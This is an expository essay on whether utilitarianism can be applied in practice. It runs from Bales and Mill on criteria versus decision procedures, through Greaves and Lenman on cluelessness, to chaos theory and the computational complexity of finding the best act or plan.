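Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of his argument, begins with the objections he wants to answer. One is that a person who sits down to compare the merits of saving and not saving a drowning man has in effect already chosen not to save him. Another is that calculation leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an agent can do A or B. Calculating which is better is itself an act, C, so the agent must first decide whether to do A, B or C. Working that out is a further act, D, and so on.

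Act utilitarians usually answer that they rely on rules of thumb, such as "keep your promises". Critics reply that the agent must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule or consider the case afresh, and that this decision restarts the regress.

Bales thinks both sides wrongly assume that anyone who accepts the act-utilitarian account of what makes acts right must also choose by estimating and comparing consequences. But the account could be true even if that method were hopeless. If throwing the drowning man a rope has the best consequences, it is the right act, whether or not the person who throws it has worked this out. The regress never starts, because the theory does not require a calculation before each act, or one about whether to calculate.

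He compares ethics with physics. People trapped in a burning building would die if they stopped to calculate whether a jump from an upper floor would kill them, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless in practice. Similarly, people can use a true criterion to know what to look for and to judge rules of thumb, laws and policies.

Mill does not use these terms, but he separates the destination from the signposts. He also complains that his critics "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". That remark is only about motives, since he means that people can act rightly without acting from a sense of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless takes him to be offering a standard of conduct and not a decision procedure. This seems right for ordinary cases, but when secondary principles conflict, Mill expects people to apply the standard directly, which makes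 it part of the procedure too.

Separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure has the awkward result that someone can act wrongly by following the procedure act utilitarians recommend. Hooker imagines an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early the day before. The best decision procedure includes a rule against lying, so she admits that she did. The truth annoys the boss and creates tension, while a lie would have gone undetected and done no harm, so by the act-utilitarian criterion she was wrong to tell the truth.

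Act utilitarians reply that which procedure is best and which act is right are different questions. Whether to blame the employee is a third, which they usually settle by the effects of blaming her. Hooker accepts that these answers are consistent but finds the combination extremely counterintuitive. It is easy to accept if she could not have known how her boss would react, just as a navigator who uses the almanac correctly can still hit an uncharted rock. It is harder to accept if she could see that a lie would do more good. Under the theory, she should then have a habit that will sometimes keep her from doing the right act, because people without the habit do worse overall.

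### Whether an unusable criterion can guide anyone

Some utilitarians try to make the theory practical by pairing the criterion with a procedure based on expected utility, in which the agent needs to know only how probable the outcomes are, not which would actually occur. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, sets out this procedure in nine steps and asks whether a doctor, Jill, could follow it. She must first list her alternatives. Feldman finds at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and prescribing them two at a time gives about 288 million options before she considers doses. For each option, she must list every outcome that is possible for all she knows and assign each a value and a probability. Feldman concludes that this task is harder than the one it was meant to replace.

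Real doctors work more as Mill describes. They choose from a short list of treatments that earlier doctors have tried on the same disease.

In *Option Ranges*, Chappell extends the objection from the procedure to the criterion. A person could do indefinitely many things at any moment, so nobody can ever know that an option was the best. Chappell argues that unless people are omniscient, they cannot use the theory to choose an act or to judge one afterwards, which makes it useless.

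This goes too far, because a single better alternative is enough to show that an act is wrong by this criterion, while showing that it is right requires comparing it with every alternative. If Jill prescribes a drug that makes her patient worse when an equally cheap one would have cured him, nobody needs to check the other 23,998 drugs to see that she could have done better. Comparing even two acts is hard because nobody can foresee some of their effects, but that problem doesn't come from the number of options.

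The criterion can also guide people indirectly. *Mill's Utilitarianism*, an introductory essay in Mill's *Collected Works*, argues that Mill's principle does not have to be the only test of what to do. People may use any other test, and different tests on different occasions, as long as the results are compatible with the principle. This helps only if somebody can find out whether the results are compatible.

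### Checking the rules

Mill defends secondary principles by arguing that they come from long experience. But a rule can also survive because it suits the people with the power to enforce it, and people who have never tried an alternative have little to compare it with. Mill admits that humanity still has much to learn about how actions affect happiness.

Checking a rule is easier than predicting the effects of one act. An investigator has no deadline, so they can wait for the results and average over many cases, where good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Averaging does not help with effects that observers always miss, such as harms too small or too spread out for anyone to trace.

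Mill had a method for judging acts whose individual effects are hard to identify. Eggleston (2017), in *Mill's Moral Standard*, discusses an 1872 letter in which Mill told the logician John Venn that imagining everyone doing the same is, for the most part, the only way to discover the tendency of a particular act. For example, the harm done by one case of tax evasion is hard to identify, but we can easily see what widespread evasion would do and then assign each evader a roughly equal share of the damage.

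The method works only if the harm grows in proportion to the number of acts. Bales discusses a case from the philosopher Richard Brandt in which it may not. A Frenchman in wartime England wants to heat his flat to 70°F, but the government has asked everyone to save gas and electricity by heating their homes to no more than 50°F. If ten million households did as he wants to do, the war might be lost, and each household's equal share of the harm would be one ten-millionth of a lost war. But if almost everyone else obeys, the extra harm from heating one flat may be nothing at all. Dividing up the imagined total would then give the wrong answer about his act, even though the imagined harm is a good reason for having the rule.

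An investigator also needs a measure of success. Bales suggests that a rule of thumb is effective if accepting it increases the number of right acts. But a procedure can produce more right acts and still result in less welfare, as an example of Hooker's shows. One decision procedure leads to 990 acts that are the best available and 10 that are disastrous. Another leads to 1,000 acts that all fall slightly short of the best. If each disaster loses 1,000 units of welfare and each slight shortfall loses 1, the first procedure loses 10,000 units and the second only 1,000. A utilitarian should therefore prefer the second, although Bales's measure ranks the first higher because it produces 990 right acts and the second produces none.

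To see this, one needs to know how much welfare each act loses, not just whether it is right. Somebody must therefore still measure welfare when moral knowledge is stored in rules, but they can do so earlier and with more time, and the person who has to act can rely on the result. R. M. Hare later built a theory of two levels of moral thinking on a similar division of labour.

### What the act and rule readings would require

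Scholars disagree about whether Mill's secondary principles only help people find the right act or are part of what makes it right. The first reading makes him an act utilitarian, and the second makes him a rule utilitarian, who holds that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most happiness.

Mill's words support both act-utilitarian and rule-utilitarian readings. He told Venn that the right way to test an action is by the consequences of that particular action. But in *Utilitarianism* he says that people can be obliged to abstain from an act whose consequences in the particular case might be good, because such acts would be harmful if people generally did them. Eggleston reports that the almanac analogy is also disputed. J. D. Mabbott and J. J. C. Smart took it to favour act utilitarianism, since a sensible sailor corrects an almanac that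 turns out to be wrong. J. O. Urmson, who read Mill as a rule utilitarian, rejected that interpretation.

The two readings call for different calculations. If Mill is an act utilitarian, every entry in the table is an estimate that the consequences of a particular act can show to be mistaken. The best table may also differ from person to person, because people differ in what they know and in how biased they are. Calculating the effects of one act often requires predicting what others will do. The Frenchman needs to know how many households will obey the government, and in a country of act utilitarians each household would need to know whether he will obey. Smart thought this circular problem called for game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another.

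If Mill is a rule utilitarian, the Frenchman does not need that prediction. He has to follow the best code, and if the code requires him to save fuel, heating his flat is wrong even if it would do no harm. But someone has to find the best code by comparing whole sets of rules, because the effect of one rule depends on which others people accept. With 20 possible rules, each of which a code may include or leave out, there are 2²⁰ codes to compare, or just over a million. For each code, the calculation has to cover what would happen if a whole society accepted it, including the time and effort needed to teach it to every new generation.

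## Whether the right act requires perfect knowledge of consequences

Act and rule utilitarians both have to compare consequences, and every choice has consequences that nobody can foresee. Critics have built an argument on this:

1. An act's rightness depends on all its consequences and on all the consequences the alternatives would have had.
2. Nobody can know all those consequences.
3. Computing whether an act is right requires knowing everything its rightness depends on.
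4. Therefore nobody can compute whether an act is right.

Even if the argument succeeds, an act could still be right, as Bales pointed out, without anyone being able to show it.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore accepted most of this argument in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). To show that an act is a duty, he wrote, we would have to know every event it will affect "throughout an infinite future", and the value of each. We would need the same knowledge about every alternative, including those the agent could never have thought of. Moore concluded that ethics cannot supply a list of duties. At most, it can show which of a few familiar alternatives will generally turn out best. He compared such a claim to an engineer's prediction that a bridge will probably bear a certain load, but considered the ethical claim less probable because we know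 much less about the causes involved.

The third premise is too strong. Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that a person comparing two acts needs to estimate only the difference between their consequences, and can ignore anything that would happen either way. If the differences stay small and local, the comparison may be easy. The argument is therefore a serious threat only if small differences keep spreading.

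Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened if a person had acted differently. Comparing an act with its alternatives requires such facts, because only the act performed has consequences. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If the world contains real chance, there is no fact about which ticket would have won the next lottery if he had gone to the pub. Even if the laws of nature fix everything, "going to the pub" could mean arriving at 24.017 seconds past 6:03 or a millisecond later, and the two arrivals might lead to very different futures. Hájek thinks claims about exactly what would have followed are false, while the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats them as indeterminate. On either view, a program searching for the best actual outcome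 would need information that no research could supply.

We can avoid this problem by using probabilities. In another of Hájek's examples, a psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. Doing so would clearly be wrong because it would create a 50 per cent chance of billions of people dying, even though it isn't true that they would die if he did it, since the coin might land the other way.

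### Choosing an act known not to be the best

Many utilitarians therefore replace actual consequences with expected utility. The best-known case for doing so comes from Frank Jackson, who adapted it from Donald Regan. Smith (2011) discusses Michael Zimmerman's numerical version in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*.

Another doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill's evidence does not show which. If she gives him nothing, he will never recover.

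| Act | Possible outcomes and their values | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill should obviously prescribe drug B, even though she knows that either A or C would do better. That choice is certain to be wrong if rightness depends on actual consequences, but it is right if rightness depends on expected utility.

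Jill can also use these numbers to work out how much the missing knowledge is worth. If *p* is the chance that drug A would cure John, its expected value is 150*p* − 100, which exceeds 40 only when *p* is above about 93 per cent. Finding out which drug is safe would raise the result from 40 to 50, so a test would be worthwhile only if its pain, delay and expense came to less than 10 units in total. If she has the probabilities, Jill can therefore calculate when to stop looking for more information.

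Zimmerman used the case to argue that expected value is the correct standard of moral obligation. He reasoned that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Jill is conscientious and prescribes drug B, so prescribing it cannot be wrong.

Smith objects that Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to do something that is probably wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 99.998 per cent likely that rightness depends on actual consequences. On Zimmerman's view, she should still prescribe drug B, although doing so is almost certainly wrong. Smith also sees no reason why the remaining 0.002 per cent should matter so much.

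Smith's other objection is that Zimmerman's reasoning would also rule out maximising expected value as the correct standard. Harry, a doctor, can leave his patient's tremor untreated or choose treatment F or G. He has no idea how probable the possible outcomes are. The worst outcomes score −30 for no treatment, −110 for F and −160 for G. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway, to avoid the risk that his patient will lose the use of a hand. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the correct standard would then be to minimise the worst possible loss, which Smith calls a wild conclusion.

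Harry's choice is less clearly sensible than Jill's. The colleague's remark is evidence that F or G is safer than Harry fears. On the probabilities Smith imagines the colleague has, the expected value of F is 7 and that of doing nothing is −24. But Smith is right that an agent can be unable to apply the expected-value standard, just as Jill is unable to apply the actual-value standard. Jill knew the chances for every drug, but people rarely know them for everything that might follow from their actions.

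### Effects that do not fade

Moore doubted that anyone could establish even a probability that one act will have better results than another. People usually forecast effects only days, months or years ahead, and never more than a few centuries. Choosing the act with the better foreseeable effects makes sense only if later effects are unlikely to reverse the comparison. Moore wrote that our "utter ignorance of the far future" does not justify that assumption.

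Moore suggested how someone might justify the assumption. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act the agent chose, so an act's effects may become negligible. Moore thought this usually happened, but said that it needed proof. J. J. C. Smart later compared an act's effects to the ripples a stone makes on a pond.

Greaves argues that it is false because acts affect who is born. Someone who helps an old lady across the road slightly changes the timing of both their journeys. They delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who will lead a different life and have different descendants. The number of people whose identity depends on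 the original act grows with each generation.

James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on this in 2000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* sets out his reasoning. Acts that affect who exists usually have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many morally important acts affect who exists, and many trivial acts help to cause others that do. The foreseeable consequences are therefore "a drop in the ocean". *The Cluelessness Objection*, on the website Utilitarianism.net, gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

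Some people reply that so many unknown effects must more or less cancel out. Greaves answers with the mathematics of random walks. A random walk is a sum of steps that are equally likely to go up or down, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose helping the old lady has a known benefit of 10 units and 10,000 independent unknown effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. The unknown effects will add up, on average, to about 80 units in one direction or the other, so helping turns out better than not helping only about 54 per cent of the time. With a million unknown effects, the figure is about 50.4 per cent.

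A discount on the future would reduce the problem. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the value of an act as a sum over time:

V(a) = Σₜ γᵗ × E[v(sₜ₊₁) | a]

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state of the world after time step *t*, v is its value, E is the expected value given the act *a*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per year, welfare 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth as much as the same welfare today. But Card and Smith see no obvious moral reason to discount. Choosing a discount to make the sum manageable would change how much future welfare counts without improving anyone's knowledge of the future.

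### Ignorance that cancels in expectation

Unknown effects may cancel in expectation even when they do not cancel in fact. In the random-walk example, each unknown effect has an expected value of zero, so helping the old lady has an expected advantage of 10 units no matter how many unknown effects there are.

Greaves defends this reply for ordinary cases. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for every story in which helping has this result, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. An agent should therefore give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out when she compares the acts.

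Lenman had rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which says to assign possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that its cover is a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, the chance of red is one half. If we divide them into red, blue, green, yellow and black, it is one fifth.

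Greaves replies that this counts only against using the principle everywhere. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should still give heads a probability of one half, and the statistics of medical trials often start from a similar assumption. She concedes that nobody has stated the right restrictions, but thinks the old lady's case clearly falls within them. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argues that the principle has no independent defence, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical reasoning altogether. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves fails to separate the cases where indifference works from those where it doesn't.

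A programmer would need the missing restrictions. People can see that two stories about an old lady mirror each other, but a program needs a rule for recognising symmetrical possibilities. The example of the book shows that whether possibilities count as symmetrical can depend on how someone divides them.

Other replies defend utilitarianism without showing that anyone can apply it. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that our ignorance of consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real external world. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply that shares Lenman's title, argues that we have to ask what matters before asking whether we can track it, and that unseen consequences plainly matter.

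### Evidence that points both ways

Symmetry does not help in cases of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think that the alternative's will, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Its high ranking among charities rested mainly on the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects population size, because the survivors may have children and parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. There are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. The political scientist Emily Clough has also worried that health services funded from abroad may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments are not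 symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

In an invented calculation, a donation brings 10 units of direct benefit, and its side effects are worth either +40 or −40. If *q* is the probability that the side effects are good, the expected value is:

10 + 40*q* − 40(1 − *q*) = 80*q* − 30

The donation is better than doing nothing if *q* is above 37.5 per cent. If the evidence puts *q* at 50 per cent, the donor should give. But if it supports every figure from 30 to 60 per cent equally well, the expected value could be anywhere from −6 to +18.

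Greaves considers representing the donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions, and compares rules for choosing with that set. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set, so it permits either donating or not donating. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative does better on any function, so it permits neither. A third rule makes it indeterminate whether each act is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. A programmer could write any of these rules in a few lines, but the donor couldn't use any of them to decide whether to donate.

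The donor could instead settle on one value for *q*, as orthodox Bayesian theories of rationality require, and the calculation would give an answer. Greaves allows that this may be the right response. She also notes that people choose jobs, have children and give up caffeine on similarly inconclusive evidence without being paralysed. But choosing a figure does not add evidence for it, so two donors with the same evidence could choose 35 and 40 per cent, and one would give while the other would not.

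Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the liberal rule, also called the maximality rule, is in tension with many of the priority rankings proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

### Recent attempts to choose without the missing evidence

One response is to leave out the effects that nobody can assess. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) call this bracketing in *Bracketing Cluelessness* and develop two versions. The bottom-up version considers each affected person separately and ignores those for whom we cannot tell which act is better. The top-down version uses the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, we can tell which act is better. They argue that bracketing favours improving the near future over trying to shape the distant one. But the bottom-up version can select an act that is worse however things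 turn out, and both versions can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Bracketing would also conflict with the utilitarian claim that everyone's welfare counts, unless it is only a guide to choosing under ignorance.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of that paper, made a more sweeping argument in a 2026 post also called *Cluelessness*. He argues that we are justified in preferring an act for its total consequences only if we have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves would assign it a higher expected value. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we cannot say what this ideal reasoner would conclude, and he thinks our understanding of the consequences for the whole cosmos is that coarse. So, on his view, concern for everyone's welfare gives us no justification for preferring any act to any other. He adds that people can still have other reasons to act, such as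 honesty or compassion.

The argument depends on the difference between uncertainty and unawareness. Jill was only uncertain, because she could list everything her drugs might do. An adviser in 1770 considering whether to fund steam engines was unaware of global warming and could not have assigned it a probability, because nobody had thought of it. Some critics reply that unknown good and bad effects should cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one unexpected effect should change our view of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. When a commenter suggested correcting the estimates in the direction the discovery suggested, he replied that the information points in several directions.

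He also considers the objection that ordinary decisions involve crude models and unforeseen effects too, yet nobody is clueless about those decisions. He replies that cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the model. That seems reasonable, but people must still judge case by case which choices are arbitrary. The donor's choice of 35 or 40 per cent looks arbitrary, while a doctor's estimate based on thousands of patients does not.

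The Effective Altruism Forum, where the post appeared, held a competition for critiques of it, which drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, published the judges' comments. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that some preferences survive even when there is no single set of probabilities. Suppose an agent cannot choose between two sets of probabilities:

| Act | Expected value on the first set | Expected value on the second set |
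|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B beats C on both sets, so the liberal rule permits C if these three acts are the only options. But the coin toss beats C on both, so the agent has a reason to prefer the toss. The comparison is easy with these invented figures, but Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that people could identify such acts in practice. Clifton also thought that being best on one set was very weak support for an act that might look terrible on another.

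Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an act. One of his formulas subtracts the midpoint of one act's range of expected values from the midpoint of the other's, then divides by the sum of the two ranges' half-widths. The donation's range of −6 to +18 has a midpoint of 6 and a half-width of 12. Doing nothing is worth exactly zero, so the donation scores 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. Clifton objected that the edges of such ranges are too vague. If 12.5 per cent were also a defensible value for *q*, the range would be −20 to +18 and the score would be about −0.05, slightly favouring not donating.

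The judges, who also included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the essays but reported no significant change in their views.

### Limits that more data would not remove

More research could settle part of the donor's problem. Demographers can study how birth rates respond when more children survive, and political scientists can compare places with and without foreign-funded clinics. Better forecasters, whether human or machine, could use the results to narrow the range for *q*. But whether a larger population is good depends partly on how to value additional lives, which data cannot settle. Other limits on foresight would remain even if researchers collected all the data they could. These limits are separate from the shortage of computing time that *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines.

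In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new forecast soon looked nothing like the old one. In a 1963 paper he showed the same sensitivity to small differences in starting values in three equations that describe a simplified fluid heated from below. Warwick Tucker later proved, with the help of a computer, that these equations behave chaotically.

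In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially until they are as large as the differences the forecast is meant to predict. If δ is the error in measuring the present, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept and λ is the rate of growth, the forecast remains useful for a time of about:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors double every two days, measuring ten times as accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. Forecasting a century ahead would require measurements accurate to about 5,500 decimal places. Card and Smith note that this problem would remain even if we had complete knowledge of how the universe works.

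Tucker's proof covers Lorenz's three equations and does not show that human history behaves the same way, although any history that depends on the weather and the timing of conceptions probably does. Chaos also leaves many averages predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Oslo on a given day ten years from now, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. Lorenz pointed out in 1972 that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. Chaos therefore makes it hopeless to compute which act will actually turn out best, but the ignorance it produces is mostly symmetrical and so cancels in expectation.

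Another limit arises because the predictor is part of the world. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, even if the laws of physics determine everything. To do so, it would need a complete and current description of itself, including the prediction it was still working out, which it could not have in time. He later applied the point to history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects human affairs, and nobody can fully predict a discovery without having already made it.

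Popper's argument affects utilitarian calculation because the long-term results of an act depend on what people, including the agent, later learn. The adviser in 1770, for example, could not have taken climate science into account. The argument does not rule out predictions by someone outside the system, and Popper accepted that many social forecasts are possible.

David Wolpert gave a more general proof in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). He defined an inference device as anything in the universe that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about that universe, whether by observing, remembering or predicting. He proved that every such device has at least one question it cannot reliably answer correctly. An example is "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, the true answer is no, and if it answers no, the true answer is yes. The proof makes no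 assumptions about the laws of physics, so it would apply even in a universe without chance or chaos and to a device with unlimited memory and speed.

Wolpert's theorem rules out a device that could answer every question about its own universe, so no machine inside the world can have the perfect knowledge that Moore described. But it guarantees only one question that a given device can't answer, and that question might have no bearing on anyone's welfare. Another device may be able to answer it, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being right about malaria, drugs or the effects of breaking a promise.

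A forecast can affect what it predicts and still be correct. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast of a quantity can allow for people's reactions to it if those reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and stay within fixed limits. Suppose a forecaster announces that a share *p* of drivers will use a bridge, and the share who then use it is 0.8 − 0.6*p*, because people avoid the crowd. If the forecaster announces 50 per cent, 50 per cent will use it. Wolpert's device can answer only yes or no, so it cannot give a middle value like this.

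## The limits that computation itself sets

Even if a machine had every fact it needed about the future, and people had settled what welfare is and how to measure it, the machine would still have to find the best act, and the search might take too long. To isolate this problem, Stenseke gives the machine an oracle, an imaginary device from computer science that answers one kind of question in a single step. This oracle takes an act as input and returns the value of its outcome.

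Choosing a single act is then easy. The machine checks each act in turn and stores the best so far, so doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the number of steps.

### Combinations and sequences of acts

People can usually do several things, though, and two acts together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. In Stenseke's example, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple from a salad bar are each delicious but disgusting together. Similarly, two drugs that each help a patient may be dangerous in combination. The machine therefore has to account for combinations. Each of *n* acts can be included or left out, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, not counting the empty one. Four acts give 4 single acts, 6 pairs, 4 triples and 1 set of all four, or 15 in total.

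Order can matter as well. Asking for a patient's consent before operating is different from asking afterward. If every order counts as a separate plan, four acts give 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 plans. The number of ordered plans grows roughly as the factorial of *n*, *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1.

| Available acts | Choosing one act | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
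| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

At one question per second, checking the combinations of 30 acts would take 34 years. At a billion questions per second, it would take about one second, but checking the ordered plans would still take more than 20 quadrillion years. Faster hardware helps little because each extra act doubles the number of combinations. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more acts in the same time.

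If the oracle's values follow no pattern, the machine must check every combination to be sure of finding the best one, because any combination it has not checked might be better.

The combinatorial explosion disappears if the value of a combination is always the sum of the values of its acts. The machine can then judge each act separately, including those with positive value and leaving out the rest. For 30 acts, that takes 30 questions. Utilitarianism adds up welfare across people, but this doesn't guarantee that the values of different acts add up. If two drugs would each give Ann 5 units of relief but would kill her if taken together, adding her welfare to Bob's doesn't remove the interaction.

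### Whether a quicker method exists

Real problems usually have some pattern. Instead of an oracle, the machine may have a short description of how the acts interact, and an algorithm might use it to find the best plan without checking every one. How often this is possible depends largely on whether P equals NP.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a tractable algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which every "yes" has a proof that a tractable algorithm can check. The question "Is there a plan worth at least 100 units of welfare?" belongs to NP if plans are short and the machine can quickly work out what any plan is worth. Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking at only 44,850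 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying all the groups.

A problem is NP-hard if a tractable algorithm for it would yield tractable algorithms for every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, no tractable algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026, two weeks after an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. But Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, as feeling "in my bones" that such a proof is not far off.

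AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs about two related questions. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof in October 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's algorithm even counts all the solutions in less than exponential time. But a problem that can be solved in less than exponential time can still be far from tractable. For example, 2 to the power of √*n* grows more slowly than an exponential but eventually overtakes every fixed power of *n*. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* says that neither company's algorithm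 makes software faster in practice.

The other question was an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. In November, both companies published proofs that the two algebraic classes differ. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that the result does not resolve P versus NP itself.

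### Predicting without an oracle

Without the oracle, the machine has to work out the probabilities of outcomes. The Utilibot was to do this with Bayesian networks, and Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley. Its eight yes-or-no variables include whether it is a public holiday, whether the station staff are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. To find the chance of a collision, a machine could add up the probabilities of every combination of values that includes a collision. Eight variables have 256 combinations, but a hundred have about 10³⁰.

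Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general. To see why, let each variable in a 3-SAT problem be the toss of a fair coin, and let an alarm ring exactly when the coins satisfy every condition. The probability of the alarm is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of coins. A machine that could always calculate this probability could therefore determine whether any 3-SAT problem has a solution.

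Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard in general. A machine could toss simulated coins a million times and count the alarms, which works well if alarms are common. But with 30 coins and a single solution, the chance of an alarm is about one in a billion, so the simulation would almost certainly produce none. A utilitarian cannot always ignore such a small chance. If the alarm stood for a catastrophe with a loss of 10 billion units of welfare, it would lower an act's expected utility by about 9 units.

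In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a tractable way to approximate probabilities in networks whose tables contain no values close to zero. That restriction excludes the alarm, whose probability of ringing is zero if the coins fail even one condition.

### Planning with partial information

A good plan also has to respond to what happens as it is carried out. The planner in the first Utilibot treated the robot's current state as known. A machine that sees only part of its situation must assign a probability to each state it might be in and revise those probabilities after every observation. It may also need to take some actions to gain information, as a doctor does when ordering a test.

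The plan then becomes a tree, with a next act for each thing the machine might observe. Suppose there are always two possible acts and two possible observations. A three-step plan specifies 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such plans. A five-step plan specifies 31 choices, so there are over two billion such plans. For ten steps, the number of plans has 308 digits.

Stenseke reports a proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that finding the best plan of this kind over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. This problem is in PSPACE because a machine can work through the tree one branch at a time and reuse the same memory. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as any other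 problem in it.

PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists think it also includes harder problems. So a proof that P equals NP would not be enough to make this kind of planning tractable. Even checking a proposed plan may be hard. In the example with two acts and two observations, a 50-step plan has about a quadrillion entries, so nobody could write it out.

Two machines can face a still harder problem even if both are utilitarians with identical values. Suppose two ambulance crews see different parts of a disaster and cannot talk to each other. Each has to choose acts that fit with the other's, which depend on things only the other can see. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that planning for such a team is NEXP-hard. NEXP is a class of problems for which even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. Some problems in NEXP provably have no tractable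 algorithm, so such planning is intractable even if P equals NP.

Omid Madani and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is undecidable if the plan has no last step. This means that no algorithm, however slow, can find the best plan for every problem of this kind.

A nearly best plan may still be computable. Suppose each step can add between 0 and 1 unit of welfare, and the machine discounts each later step by a further 1 per cent. All the steps after the first 917 are then together worth less than 0.01 units, so the machine can plan for 917 steps and ignore the rest. The search could still take too long to be practical, but it would end. Without a discount, the machine may have no point at which it can safely stop.

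### Judging a plan that someone else has made

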